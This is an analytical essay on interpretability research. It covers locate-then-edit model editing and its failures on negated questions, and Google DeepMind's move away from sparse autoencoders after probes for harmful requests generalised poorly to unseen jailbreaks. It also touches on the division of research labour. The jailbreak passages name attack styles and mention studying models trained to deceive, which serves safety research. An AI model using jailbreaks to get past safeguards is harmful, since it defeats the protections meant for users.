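Work on model editing continued after the 2023 result from Hase and colleagues, and in 2026 researchers were still publishing new methods under the old name, locate-then-edit. Later evidence about what an edit does to a model has been more damaging than the 2023 result.

### What the successors changed

MEMIT's best-known successors are PMET, EMMET and AlphaEdit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that most methods in this family solve versions of one problem. Let $W$ be the MLP matrix that a researcher wants to edit, $K_0$ and $V_0$ the keys and values she wants to preserve, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. She looks for the change $\Delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

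$$\lambda_1\,\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The first term measures how badly the new facts fit, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the old ones. MEMIT balances the two. If $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts must fit exactly, as in ROME and in EMMET, which extends ROME to many facts at once. If $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the old values may not change at all, as in AlphaEdit. PMET differs in the earlier search for the new value, where it adjusts attention and MLP outputs together. It then writes only the MLP part into the weights.

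Much of the recent work concerns editing facts one after another, because repeated editing can ruin a model. For example, suppose that $W$ is a single number, every key is 1, the preserved keys also contribute 1, and each new edit is meant to increase $W$ by 1. A method that doesn't account for earlier edits adds $1/(1+1)$ every time, so after 1,000 edits $W$ has grown by 500. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, so edit number $t$ adds only $1/(t+1)$, and the total is about 6.5. Solving for all 1,000 edits together gives a total of $1000/1001$, or almost 1.

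*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives an update that reproduces this joint solution one edit at a time, by partly undoing earlier changes as it adds new ones. The equivalence is exact only when each layer has its own objective. In the experiments, weights grew in the order the theory predicts. Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, still gave the inserted answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 single edits using MEMIT with the new update. Between the thousandth edit and the last, the model's scores on four general language tests fell by at most three points. The ordinary versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed on Llama 3 by about 2,000 edits.

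Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, found a fault in how MEMIT shares a change among the layers it edits. When they inserted each layer's share separately, the first layer's share raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1 in all three models they tried, while a value computed for that layer raised it by nearly 1. They therefore edited only the first and last of these layers, with a separately computed value for each. This improved 86 of 96 results across four methods. For example, MEMIT's success rate after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 rose from about 66% to nearly 100%.

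Their finding fits the 2023 result well, since an edit computed for a given layer again worked at every layer tested, though they tried only the usual range of layers. They don't make this connection or cite Hase and colleagues, and they describe causal tracing as the way to find the layers where a model stores knowledge.

### Who cites the 2023 result

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how the field treats that result. Two are the papers above on improving the methods. Two more criticise the field. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) questions its tests, and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether edits change what a model knows. The fifth is the study of masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden text instead of writing from left to right.

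| Paper | Where its edited layers came from | Cites Hase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | EasyEdit's versions of the methods | No |
| Liu and colleagues | EasyEdit | No |
| Li and colleagues | The usual ranges, credited to causal tracing | No |
| *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | The AlphaEdit paper | No |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Its own trials | Yes, as a caveat and as a reason for the trials |

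One citation in five papers is not enough to estimate a citation rate, because the papers were not chosen at random, two of them share several authors, and the sample leaves out the papers that introduced PMET, EMMET and AlphaEdit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, which is about choosing layers, discusses follow-up work on the question. A researcher may also know the result and see no need to mention it in a paper about something else.

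But the claim that failed in 2023 still appears in some of these papers. Liu and colleagues write that causal tracing identifies the layer where a change most effectively steers the model towards the new answer, which is very close to what Hase and colleagues tested and rejected. Liu and colleagues are among the field's harshest critics, so they can't have made this mistake out of a wish to defend model editing. They probably took the description from earlier papers, just as they took the layers from EasyEdit.

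Copying the choice of layers from earlier work may also have made edits worse. The diffusion study measured editing success for every group of four neighbouring layers in Llama 3 and chose layers 1 to 4. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* and Li and colleagues both used layers 4 to 8 for the same model. The difference may not matter much, because other groups could have scored nearly as well, and the diffusion study did not consider damage to other facts when choosing layers.

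### Tests closer to ordinary use

Yang and colleagues tested whether edits could correct a model's mistakes in ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. After editing, Llama 2 answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average across six editing methods, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

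The scoring was a bigger problem than the questions. When Yang and colleagues applied their stricter scoring to CounterFact, the dataset that came with ROME, average success fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. They then tested Llama 3 on 3,000 questions, changing the scoring one step at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
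| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| A second model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

In the usual test, the experimenter supplies the correct earlier words before the model produces each next word. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with "Albert" can still get credit for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The experimenter also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Without that cut, edited models often continued past the answer. One kept repeating Röntgen's name, and another answered "April 1st" and then added something false. A user might forgive the repetition, so the last row probably counts some tolerable answers as failures.

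The 38.5% average also understates how well locate-then-edit methods performed, because it includes two methods that attach extra memory to a model, which scored 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, a substantial improvement on questions the model had previously got wrong. But ordinary fine-tuning, a simpler method, scored 61.1%. In single edits across the three models Yang and colleagues tested, ROME had no consistent advantage over fine-tuning. It was clearly better on one model and slightly worse on the other two.

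Results were much worse after 1,000 edits in sequence. Neither ROME nor MEMIT answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly on any model. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when given all 1,000 facts at once, as its designers intended, but even then no method reached 30%.

Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which is designed for sequential edits. The later papers report good results after thousands of such edits, but their main results come from the standard datasets CounterFact and ZsRE, scored in the usual way. These results don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the models had to generate their own answers.

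### Asking the opposite question

Liu and colleagues tested whether an edit changes a fact or merely links two names. For example, an edit might be meant to make a model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. If the model has learned this as a new fact, it should not also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The researchers tested nine methods on four datasets and two models, phrasing both the edits and the questions in positive and negated form. The figures below are for MEMIT on Llama 3 and show how often the model produced exactly the inserted answer.

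| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The values in the second and fourth columns should be low, but they are high on three datasets. The other methods gave broadly similar results on Llama 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits exploit shortcuts, much as an attacker can add faint noise to a picture of a panda to make an image classifier label it a gibbon. They say all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

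The Wiki-Counterfact row doesn't support such a strong claim. In that row, the edited model rarely gave the new answer to a negated question, although it still ranked that answer above the old one about 80% of the time. The negation tables also have no figures for the unedited models. If an unedited model often completes "is not" with "French", the failure in the second column is partly due to a weakness with negation that the model had before the edit.

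This objection is weaker against the fourth column, where the researchers edited the model with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, and the model then said it was English. An unedited model is unlikely to answer "English". In Li and colleagues' tests, unedited Llama 3 ranked CounterFact's false answer above the true one in only about 8% of cases.

This failure is unsurprising given how the methods work. They change what an MLP adds at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux". The model reads from left to right, so it hasn't reached "is" or "is not" by then, and the key is the same in both cases. The search for a new value then favours any value that makes the model output "English". Later layers could still take account of "not", but the procedure doesn't ensure that they do.

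In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked edited models to judge the inserted statement true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 called it true in 64.6% of the counted Multi-CounterFact cases, and Qwen2.5 in only 37.3%. Both models had nearly always produced the new answer when asked to complete the sentence. The percentages are somewhat too low because the researchers left out cases in which a model said "true" both before and after the edit, but kept those in which it switched from "true" to "false". The gap between the completion and true-or-false results is probably too large for this to explain fully, especially for Qwen2.5.

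### The case for carrying on

The best defence of model editing is that it never needed causal tracing. Researchers can choose which layers to edit by trying each range on a few hundred facts and keeping the one that works best, as the diffusion study did with 500. ROME and MEMIT corrected more than half of the mistakes in Yang and colleagues' single-edit tests, regardless of why they worked.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows why trials can be a better guide to editing than tracing. Tracing matched editing success much less closely in one of its models, Dream, than in another, LLaDA. Two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLPs, agreed almost perfectly with tracing in Dream, which suggests that tracing had not failed there. Edits in Dream worked over a much wider range of layers than the ones that seemed to matter for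 recall. This supports Hase and colleagues' view that tracing is a guide to recall, not to editing.

The practical defence is weaker against the later findings. Choosing better layers won't help if the edited model doesn't distinguish "is" from "is not". Editing also has to compete with other practical methods, the simplest of which is to put the new fact in the prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that approaches like this may do better at question answering, but they left them out of their comparison. Liu and colleagues exclude methods that look up facts in an external store. A company that wants its model to give the name of a new chief executive would want to see editing compared with these alternatives.

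### Is model editing degenerating?

Lakatos's test begins by identifying which claim a programme's members refuse to give up. For locate-then-edit, the best candidate is the claim that MLP layers store facts as keys and values, so that writing a new value for a subject updates the fact. Every successor described here keeps this assumption. The belief that tracing shows where to write was easier to give up.

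The diffusion study no longer relied on that belief and used trials instead. The other papers kept it in their descriptions of the method, but it had little effect because they took their layers from earlier publications. Most of the effort went into addressing a different failure, the collapse of models after many edits, by protecting old keys, sharing a change between layers, and keeping the weights from growing.

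Some of these changes led to new predictions that came true. The theory of weight growth correctly predicted which methods would be more stable. In the diffusion study, editing a four-token answer succeeded only 27% of the time in LLaDA and 34% in Dream, compared with 89% and 95% in similar left-to-right models. The researchers suspected that their edits prepared the model only for an answer in which every token was still hidden, whereas a diffusion model usually has to continue from a partly filled answer. When they included partly filled answers in the search for the new value, success rose to 73% and 80%. These successes concern the editing formula and the way diffusion models write, so they provide little evidence about whether MLPs store facts.

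In a left-to-right model, edits work well at the last token of a subject's name, partly because that is the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. This reason doesn't apply to diffusion models such as Dream and LLaDA, where every token can draw on the whole sentence. Yet the best place to edit them was still the last token of the name, in the MLPs of early to middle layers. Dream may have inherited this arrangement from the left-to-right model it began as, but LLaDA was trained from scratch, so inheritance can't explain the result there.

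Lakatos would probably give the programme only partial credit for this result. The researchers treated the question as open, and the original explanation didn't clearly imply the answer. In one of the smaller diffusion models, tracing even pointed to the first token of the name, while editing worked best at the last. But the view of MLPs as a store of facts did suggest where to look, and people who thought edits work equally well anywhere would not have expected the result.

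Locate-then-edit looks like a degenerating research programme if it is judged as an account of where models store facts, with successful edits as the evidence. Its central prediction about layers failed, and work on successor methods has mostly stopped testing it. The negation results add to the doubt, because a model that had really stored a new fact should handle its denial better than the edited models did.

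As a practical programme, model editing has made progress on its own tests but hasn't yet shown much on harder ones, so it is too early to call it "degenerating". A single experiment could settle a good deal. Researchers could test the newest sequential methods on 1,000 of Yang and colleagues' questions, add negated versions, and let the models answer freely. They would then compare the edited models with the unedited model and with a version given the new facts in its prompt. If the edited models did well against both, the practical programme would have a strong claim to be progressing. Five papers are also a narrow basis for judging such an active field, and other papers could easily contain a successful prediction.

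### What tools, benchmarks and careers explain

In these papers, researchers reuse one another's choices. Yang and colleagues ran every method through EasyEdit, Liu and colleagues took their choice of layers from it, and the diffusion study used its settings for the left-to-right models. Li and colleagues copied their baseline results from the AlphaEdit paper to save the energy needed to repeat them. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare, but it also means a choice of layers can pass from paper to paper without anyone checking it again.

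All five papers use CounterFact or an expanded version of it. About 98% of its inserted answers are a single token long in Llama 3's vocabulary, so a method can score very well on it and still fail on longer answers, as the diffusion study found. A new method's inventors also have good reason to choose CounterFact, since reviewers expect a comparison with earlier methods on the same data. This does not prove that the benchmark kept anyone in the field, which would require knowing what researchers would have done if a harder test had been standard from the start.

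There is even less evidence about careers. Liu and colleagues' critique and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* share five names, presumably belonging to the same people. In 2025 they called for an urgent reconsideration of the field's basis before further advances, yet in 2026 they published an advance that deals with collapse after many edits. Its main results include no negated questions. Their publications don't show whether they needed another paper in their area of expertise, started the second project before finishing the first, or decided that editing was worth improving while its foundations remained in doubt.

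## Alignment teams that stopped, and teams that read the same evidence differently

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its plans after bad results, unlike the critics of model editing who went on to improve it. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder (SAE) research lower priority, and published an experiment that had contributed to the decision. Other researchers read the same results and continued working on SAEs, some for good reasons.

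### Testing classifiers on new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a downstream task on which SAEs might have an advantage, so they chose recognising harmful requests, including ones disguised with a jailbreak (text designed to make a model ignore its safeguards). A classifier can do well on its training data by learning the wrong pattern. If most of the harmful examples use role-play, it may learn to recognise role-play and miss a harmful request that uses a different trick.

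A linear probe scores a prompt by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, and training can choose any direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the space of activations. The team compared this with a sparse probe, which uses only a small set $S$ of dictionary entries:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of entry $i$, and training sets the weights $a_i$. The team tried sets of 1 to 50 entries. It assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the dictionary would have entries for those concepts. It therefore expected sparse probes to beat the linear probe on new jailbreaks, though not on familiar prompts.

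To test this, it built an out-of-distribution test set, meaning one that differs systematically from the training data. The table compares the two sets.

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four, including role-plays and a computer-generated string of text | Two others, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless tasks built around a harmful request | Count its words; ignore it in a list of instructions | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
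| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A request to count the words in a harmful instruction looks dangerous but isn't, so a classifier that only reacts to alarming words will wrongly flag it.

The team scored each classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is then 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a cut-off, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a company would get in practice.

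By this measure, the linear probe's score of about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks left almost no room for improvement. The best single dictionary entry couldn't separate the training examples properly. About 20 entries could, but they scored lower than the probe on the new jailbreaks. The further training on chat transcripts closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on unseen prompts of the familiar kinds. On the new jailbreaks it lowered the score by 0.048, so the probe put about 1 pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of 1 in 1,000. This probe could draw on every dictionary entry, so the limit on the number of entries can't fully explain the failure. The dictionaries had apparently lost information that mattered for the new prompts.

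Smith and colleagues also consider explanations more favourable to SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would fail even with a perfect dictionary. Or the dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as neatly as real ones, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to use the real ones. A person could fix that by reading the entries and removing the misleading ones. The team had already used SAEs in a similar way to clean its dataset. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, though the team thinks it could probably have found the same faults without them, given more time.

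### One failure among several

The team called these results disheartening but not enough on their own to change its direction, and its members disagreed about how much weight to give them. It changed direction because SAEs had other problems as well. They had done worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). They also had known defects, such as feature absorption, in which a general entry fails to respond in some cases because a more specific entry responds instead.

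The team was also troubled by the lack of clear successes. Most of the successes measured against a proper baseline involved simple concepts, such as recognising regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. No single failure proved much, since any one task might be a bad fit for SAEs. But if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should by then have found important tasks where they beat the baselines.

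This is a reasonable way to combine weak evidence. Suppose SAEs are 1.5 times as likely to fail on any one task if they are a minor tool as they are if they are a major advance. Someone who starts out undecided should put the chance of a major advance at 40% after one failure and about 16% after four.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but these were not entirely independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, both on the DeepMind team, also co-wrote the largest study of SAE probes, and their colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the study on removing knowledge. People who work together can make the same mistakes. But they had all put work into SAEs, so wishful thinking would have pushed their results in favour of SAEs.

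### The study of 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already uses ordinary classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task they tried five ordinary methods, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

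The validation step guards against lucky results. With so many tasks, SAE probes are bound to score highest on some test sets by chance, but those wins are useful only if someone can tell beforehand which tasks they will be on. The researchers were at first excited by wins on very noisy datasets. When they had to choose a method without seeing the test scores, they could no longer reliably pick the winner.

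With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and Engels had expected no advantage there. They hoped for one in harder conditions, where a linear probe has trouble learning the right direction, so they tried four:

- very few training examples, down to two
- one answer much rarer than the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the examples
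- test data that differed from the training data

SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of them.

A dictionary entry that seemed to stand for living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A sparse probe built on this entry would look easy to understand, but its user would be wrong about what it detects.

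Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a task about misuse of biology. They had used each entry's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni's team copied Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The team then let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to use, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

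They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Yet reconstruction had improved over the same period, according to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*.

The study did find SAEs useful for spotting labelling errors. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE entry kept disagreeing with the labels and often seemed to be right. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they rejected 25% of the labels. On the sentences with bad labels, the single SAE entry was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. The researchers later found that they could also use an ordinary probe to find labelling errors, but existing SAE tools made the search easier.

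A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that the study used the same layer of the model for every task, the one that was best on average for the ordinary methods. If a model represents some concept cleanly only at another layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak clues, while a sparse probe can't. The reply was that the choice of layer probably made little difference but did favour ordinary probes somewhat. The commenter also doubted that even an ideal SAE would do well on such tasks, and the paper allows that a perfect dictionary might have only a mild advantage.

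### What the team kept

agarriga describes the DeepMind team as stopping work on SAEs and starting to work on probes. The decision was narrower than that. The team meant to do less research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for a while, but to keep using them to explore puzzling behaviour and find faults in datasets. Its new subjects included comparing a model before and after further training, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

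The team said it might return to SAE research if it found a particularly important and tractable question, or if someone made significant progress on the method's main defects. Neither condition includes a figure or a date, so it is hard to say whether later work has met them. The release of Gemma Scope 2 nine months later doesn't show whether they were met, because the team was mainly supplying dictionaries for other people to use.

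The decision came about a year and a half after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, which drew many researchers to SAEs. Several things made leaving easier. The team had other projects that suited its skills, and it says that Google gives it a lot of freedom to choose its research. LessWrong's curators also featured the post announcing the decision and praised its negative results.

Teams also lose less by stopping if they can hand over unfinished work instead of having to finish it or throw it away. This team had been trying a change to the SAE training loss that discourages entries from responding to more than about 10% of tokens. When a critic suggested that the change might only hide the problem, a team member agreed this was plausible and said they would have checked further if they were continuing with SAEs. The team published it anyway so that others could build on it.

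### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Sam Marks thought the experiments were worth doing but disagreed with Nanda about what they tested. Nanda had listed three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and break activations down completely. He took the probing results as evidence about the second and third. Marks replied that an SAE could do both perfectly and still not produce sparse probes that generalise better. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs.

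To illustrate his point, suppose a perfect dictionary has 200 entries, each for a different kind of harm. A probe restricted to 20 of them will miss most kinds, while a linear probe can combine all 200. The sparse probe fails because of the restriction, not because of any flaw in the dictionary.

Nanda answered that the experiment was only one part of his reasoning, though an emotionally salient one. He argued that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second. He thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the dictionaries were bad.

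Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure doesn't show that the dictionary is incomplete. But the check on reconstructions isn't limited to a few entries, and it showed that information was missing. That supports Nanda's claim about the decomposition better than the headline result does. Nanda also has the stronger case on usefulness for this task, though Marks's reply that the team could have chosen a more promising task is fair.

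Marks suggested a different kind of test, in which people read the dictionary entries and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had tried this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the entries related to gender without needing any examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the method would work on harder tasks.

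He still thinks some problems will need this approach because no dataset can separate the good explanation from the bad one. For example, a model might answer questions with what it believes or with what it expects the person to believe. When the two beliefs agree, both kinds of model give the same answers, so those examples can't teach a probe the difference. A commenter doubted this would happen often in practice if a team put as much effort into collecting data as it would otherwise put into interpretability. Much of the disagreement about the value of SAEs depends on who is right about this.

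Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of the test Marks preferred, with a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight entries by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when moved to that data. The result is discouraging, but three tasks are too few to rule out the idea.

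Another commenter argued that the model may represent harm slightly differently from the researchers' labels. An SAE that had found the model's version would then do worse than a probe trained on those labels, even though the SAE described the model more accurately. The commenter proposed testing whether dictionary entries predict what the model will do next, such as refuse a request. DeepMind's experiment couldn't test this, because its labels didn't depend on whether the model refused.

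### How others carried on

Some researchers accepted most of the evidence but still thought SAEs were worth improving. agarriga calls the reaction against them an overcorrection. He believes that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He estimates that they still explain only about 80% of the variation in activations, and suggests new ways of training them, such as using earlier tokens to help choose which entries should be active.

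His position doesn't come from having invested in the method. He says SAEs never helped his own research, which was on small networks he could analyse by hand, and that he avoided disappointment because he hadn't followed the excitement in 2024. But even if the goal requires some way of finding a model's concepts, it doesn't follow that the way will be a better SAE.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* is more cautious. It says it is reasonable to keep working on an ambitious form of SAE if someone has a promising direction, as long as nobody mistakes this for a belief that current SAEs work well.

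Anthropic continued to use related tools. In 2025 its researchers traced how a model arrives at an answer with cross-layer transcoders, which also use a learned dictionary but try to reproduce the model's computation across several layers. Such a dictionary is imperfect, so researchers keep track of what it misses:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

An imperfect dictionary can still be useful for particular questions. The activations $\mathbf{x}$ are the sum of the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and an error $\mathbf{e}$, and the error appears as a separate item in the explanation. When the error contributes little to an answer, the dictionary entries probably explain that answer fairly well, and when it contributes a lot, researchers can see that something important is missing. Conmy called the transcoder work exciting but thought a lot still had to go right before such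 methods made models safer in ways that other methods couldn't.

According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic explores interesting questions about a model with dictionary entries, probes and steering until it understands what is going on. It uses measurable tasks mostly as a final check. In one project, researchers set out to learn what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is and spent a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would help the model resist jailbreaks. DeepMind's team says the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a measurable task from the start.

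DeepMind's team thinks this looser approach suits researchers who have unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doesn't recommend it to most others. Both teams choose among several tools, and Anthropic used a simpler technique than SAEs when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap between them is smaller than if one had simply stopped and the other persisted. They differ more over how early a project should have to show results on a measurable task.

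### DeepMind's judgement nine months later

The DeepMind team published a criticism of its own reliance on reconstruction error in December 2025. It had started working on SAEs because they might make any activation interpretable. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it learned little about whether they could, beyond clearing basic hurdles such as showing that the method still worked on very large models. The team thinks it would have progressed much faster with tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

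The team criticised how it had measured progress, but did not say that trying SAEs had been a mistake. With better measures, it might have stopped working on them sooner, or found their strengths sooner and continued. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a labelled dataset instead once researchers know what they want to study.

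The team also mentions a result against its conclusion, from another group that found SAE-based classifiers better at detecting personal information, although not when the data were only in English. This result is useful because the original prediction was about unfamiliar data in general, and testing one kind of request can't settle it.

A team that has changed direction has some reason to be hard on its earlier work, because that makes the change look wiser. Nobody knows what another year of SAE research would have produced. But the main criticism, that the team couldn't say what a given reduction in error was worth, doesn't depend on hindsight, since someone could have raised it in early 2024.

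### MIRI, Redwood Research and Lee Sharkey

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, announced in 2020 that it was moving away from research directions it had begun in 2017. Theoretical work has no simple baseline, such as a linear probe, to compare against, so a team has to judge it mostly by how much progress it has made, and three years is a short time for that. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's account of its own change, one commenter writes that MIRI had hoped for fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, no longer thinks this plausible. The commenter disagrees and worries that younger researchers will give up on the idea without ever learning what it was.

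Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had developed causal scrubbing, a strict test for explanations of a model's behaviour. Researchers replace the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still performs as well. In one study of a model with only two layers, they revised their explanation four times and recovered 86% of the performance. They didn't expect ever to reach an explanation that was fully specific or fully understandable to people.

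By 2023 Redwood seemed to have left interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël suspected that Redwood had decided most goals were easier to reach without interpretability. This is an outsider's guess that supports the article's own argument, but it is consistent with the causal scrubbing result. Redwood was also already searching for inputs that make a model fail, and moving people to an existing project is easier than starting a new one.

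Lee Sharkey stopped working on SAEs but stayed in interpretability. He co-wrote one of the two 2023 papers that introduced SAEs for language models, and a 2024 paper on a better way to train them. His group then turned to decomposing a model's weights. agarriga says the group had theoretical reasons, about what concepts in these models really are. DeepMind's team gave mostly practical reasons.

Sharkey's move was probably one of the easier ones, since weight decomposition is similar enough to SAEs that much of the expertise carries over. It also shows that researchers who helped to invent a method can be among the first to leave it. His group gave up one set of assumptions but kept the larger aim of breaking a network into parts that people can understand. Whether that counts as stopping depends on which of these a reader takes to be the hard core, in Lakatos's sense.

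### Stops that nobody announces

Teams that publicly stop are an unrepresentative sample of teams whose methods have run into trouble. Many researchers presumably start writing about something else without announcing that they have stopped. A team with an attractive new project has a better reason to announce the change than one that has run out of money, and a well-known team can expect readers to admire its honesty.

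Unequal reporting can distort comparisons between teams. Suppose ten rich teams and ten poor ones all get equally bad results, and five of each stop. If four of the rich teams announce it but only one of the poor ones does, an observer who counts announcements may conclude that money makes it much easier to stop, although the same number of rich and poor teams stopped.

Teams also choose which reasons to report. A team explaining its decision will probably mention failed experiments before a departed colleague or a funder's change of priorities. DeepMind's account is unusually detailed, and anyone with the same dictionaries and similar data can check its figures, but readers must rely on the team to say how much each result influenced its decision.

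A fairer sample would start with everyone who published on SAEs in 2024, whether or not they later said anything about stopping. Someone could look up what each of them was publishing two years later and ask those who had moved to other work why. The sample would also include people who kept going after the bad results of 2025 and show how many of them have since beaten a strong baseline.

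## When persistence by some researchers helps the whole field

If everyone who worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 had left after the bad results of 2025, nobody would find out whether the method could be fixed. A field may gain when a few people keep working on a method longer than the evidence warrants. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when this helps, and it depends a lot on how many people persist.

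### Dividing people between two methods

By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. In the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit was among the few who supported continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, thinks it was good for both sciences that a few people held out, even if it was unreasonable of them. Du Toit turned out to be right and Priestley wrong, so the argument doesn't depend on the minority being right.

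Kitcher illustrates the problem with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building can reveal this structure, so they never find it.

In an invented example, $n$ people using method A succeed with probability $0.6(1-0.7^n)$, and $n$ people using method B succeed with probability $0.3(1-0.7^n)$. Each method has a ceiling, 0.6 or 0.3, that no number of people can raise, and each extra person adds less than the one before. Suppose that ten people are available and that the two outcomes are independent. With seven on A and three on B, the chance that at least one method succeeds is

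$$1-(1-0.551)(1-0.197)\approx 0.64$$

| People on A | People on B | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.29 |

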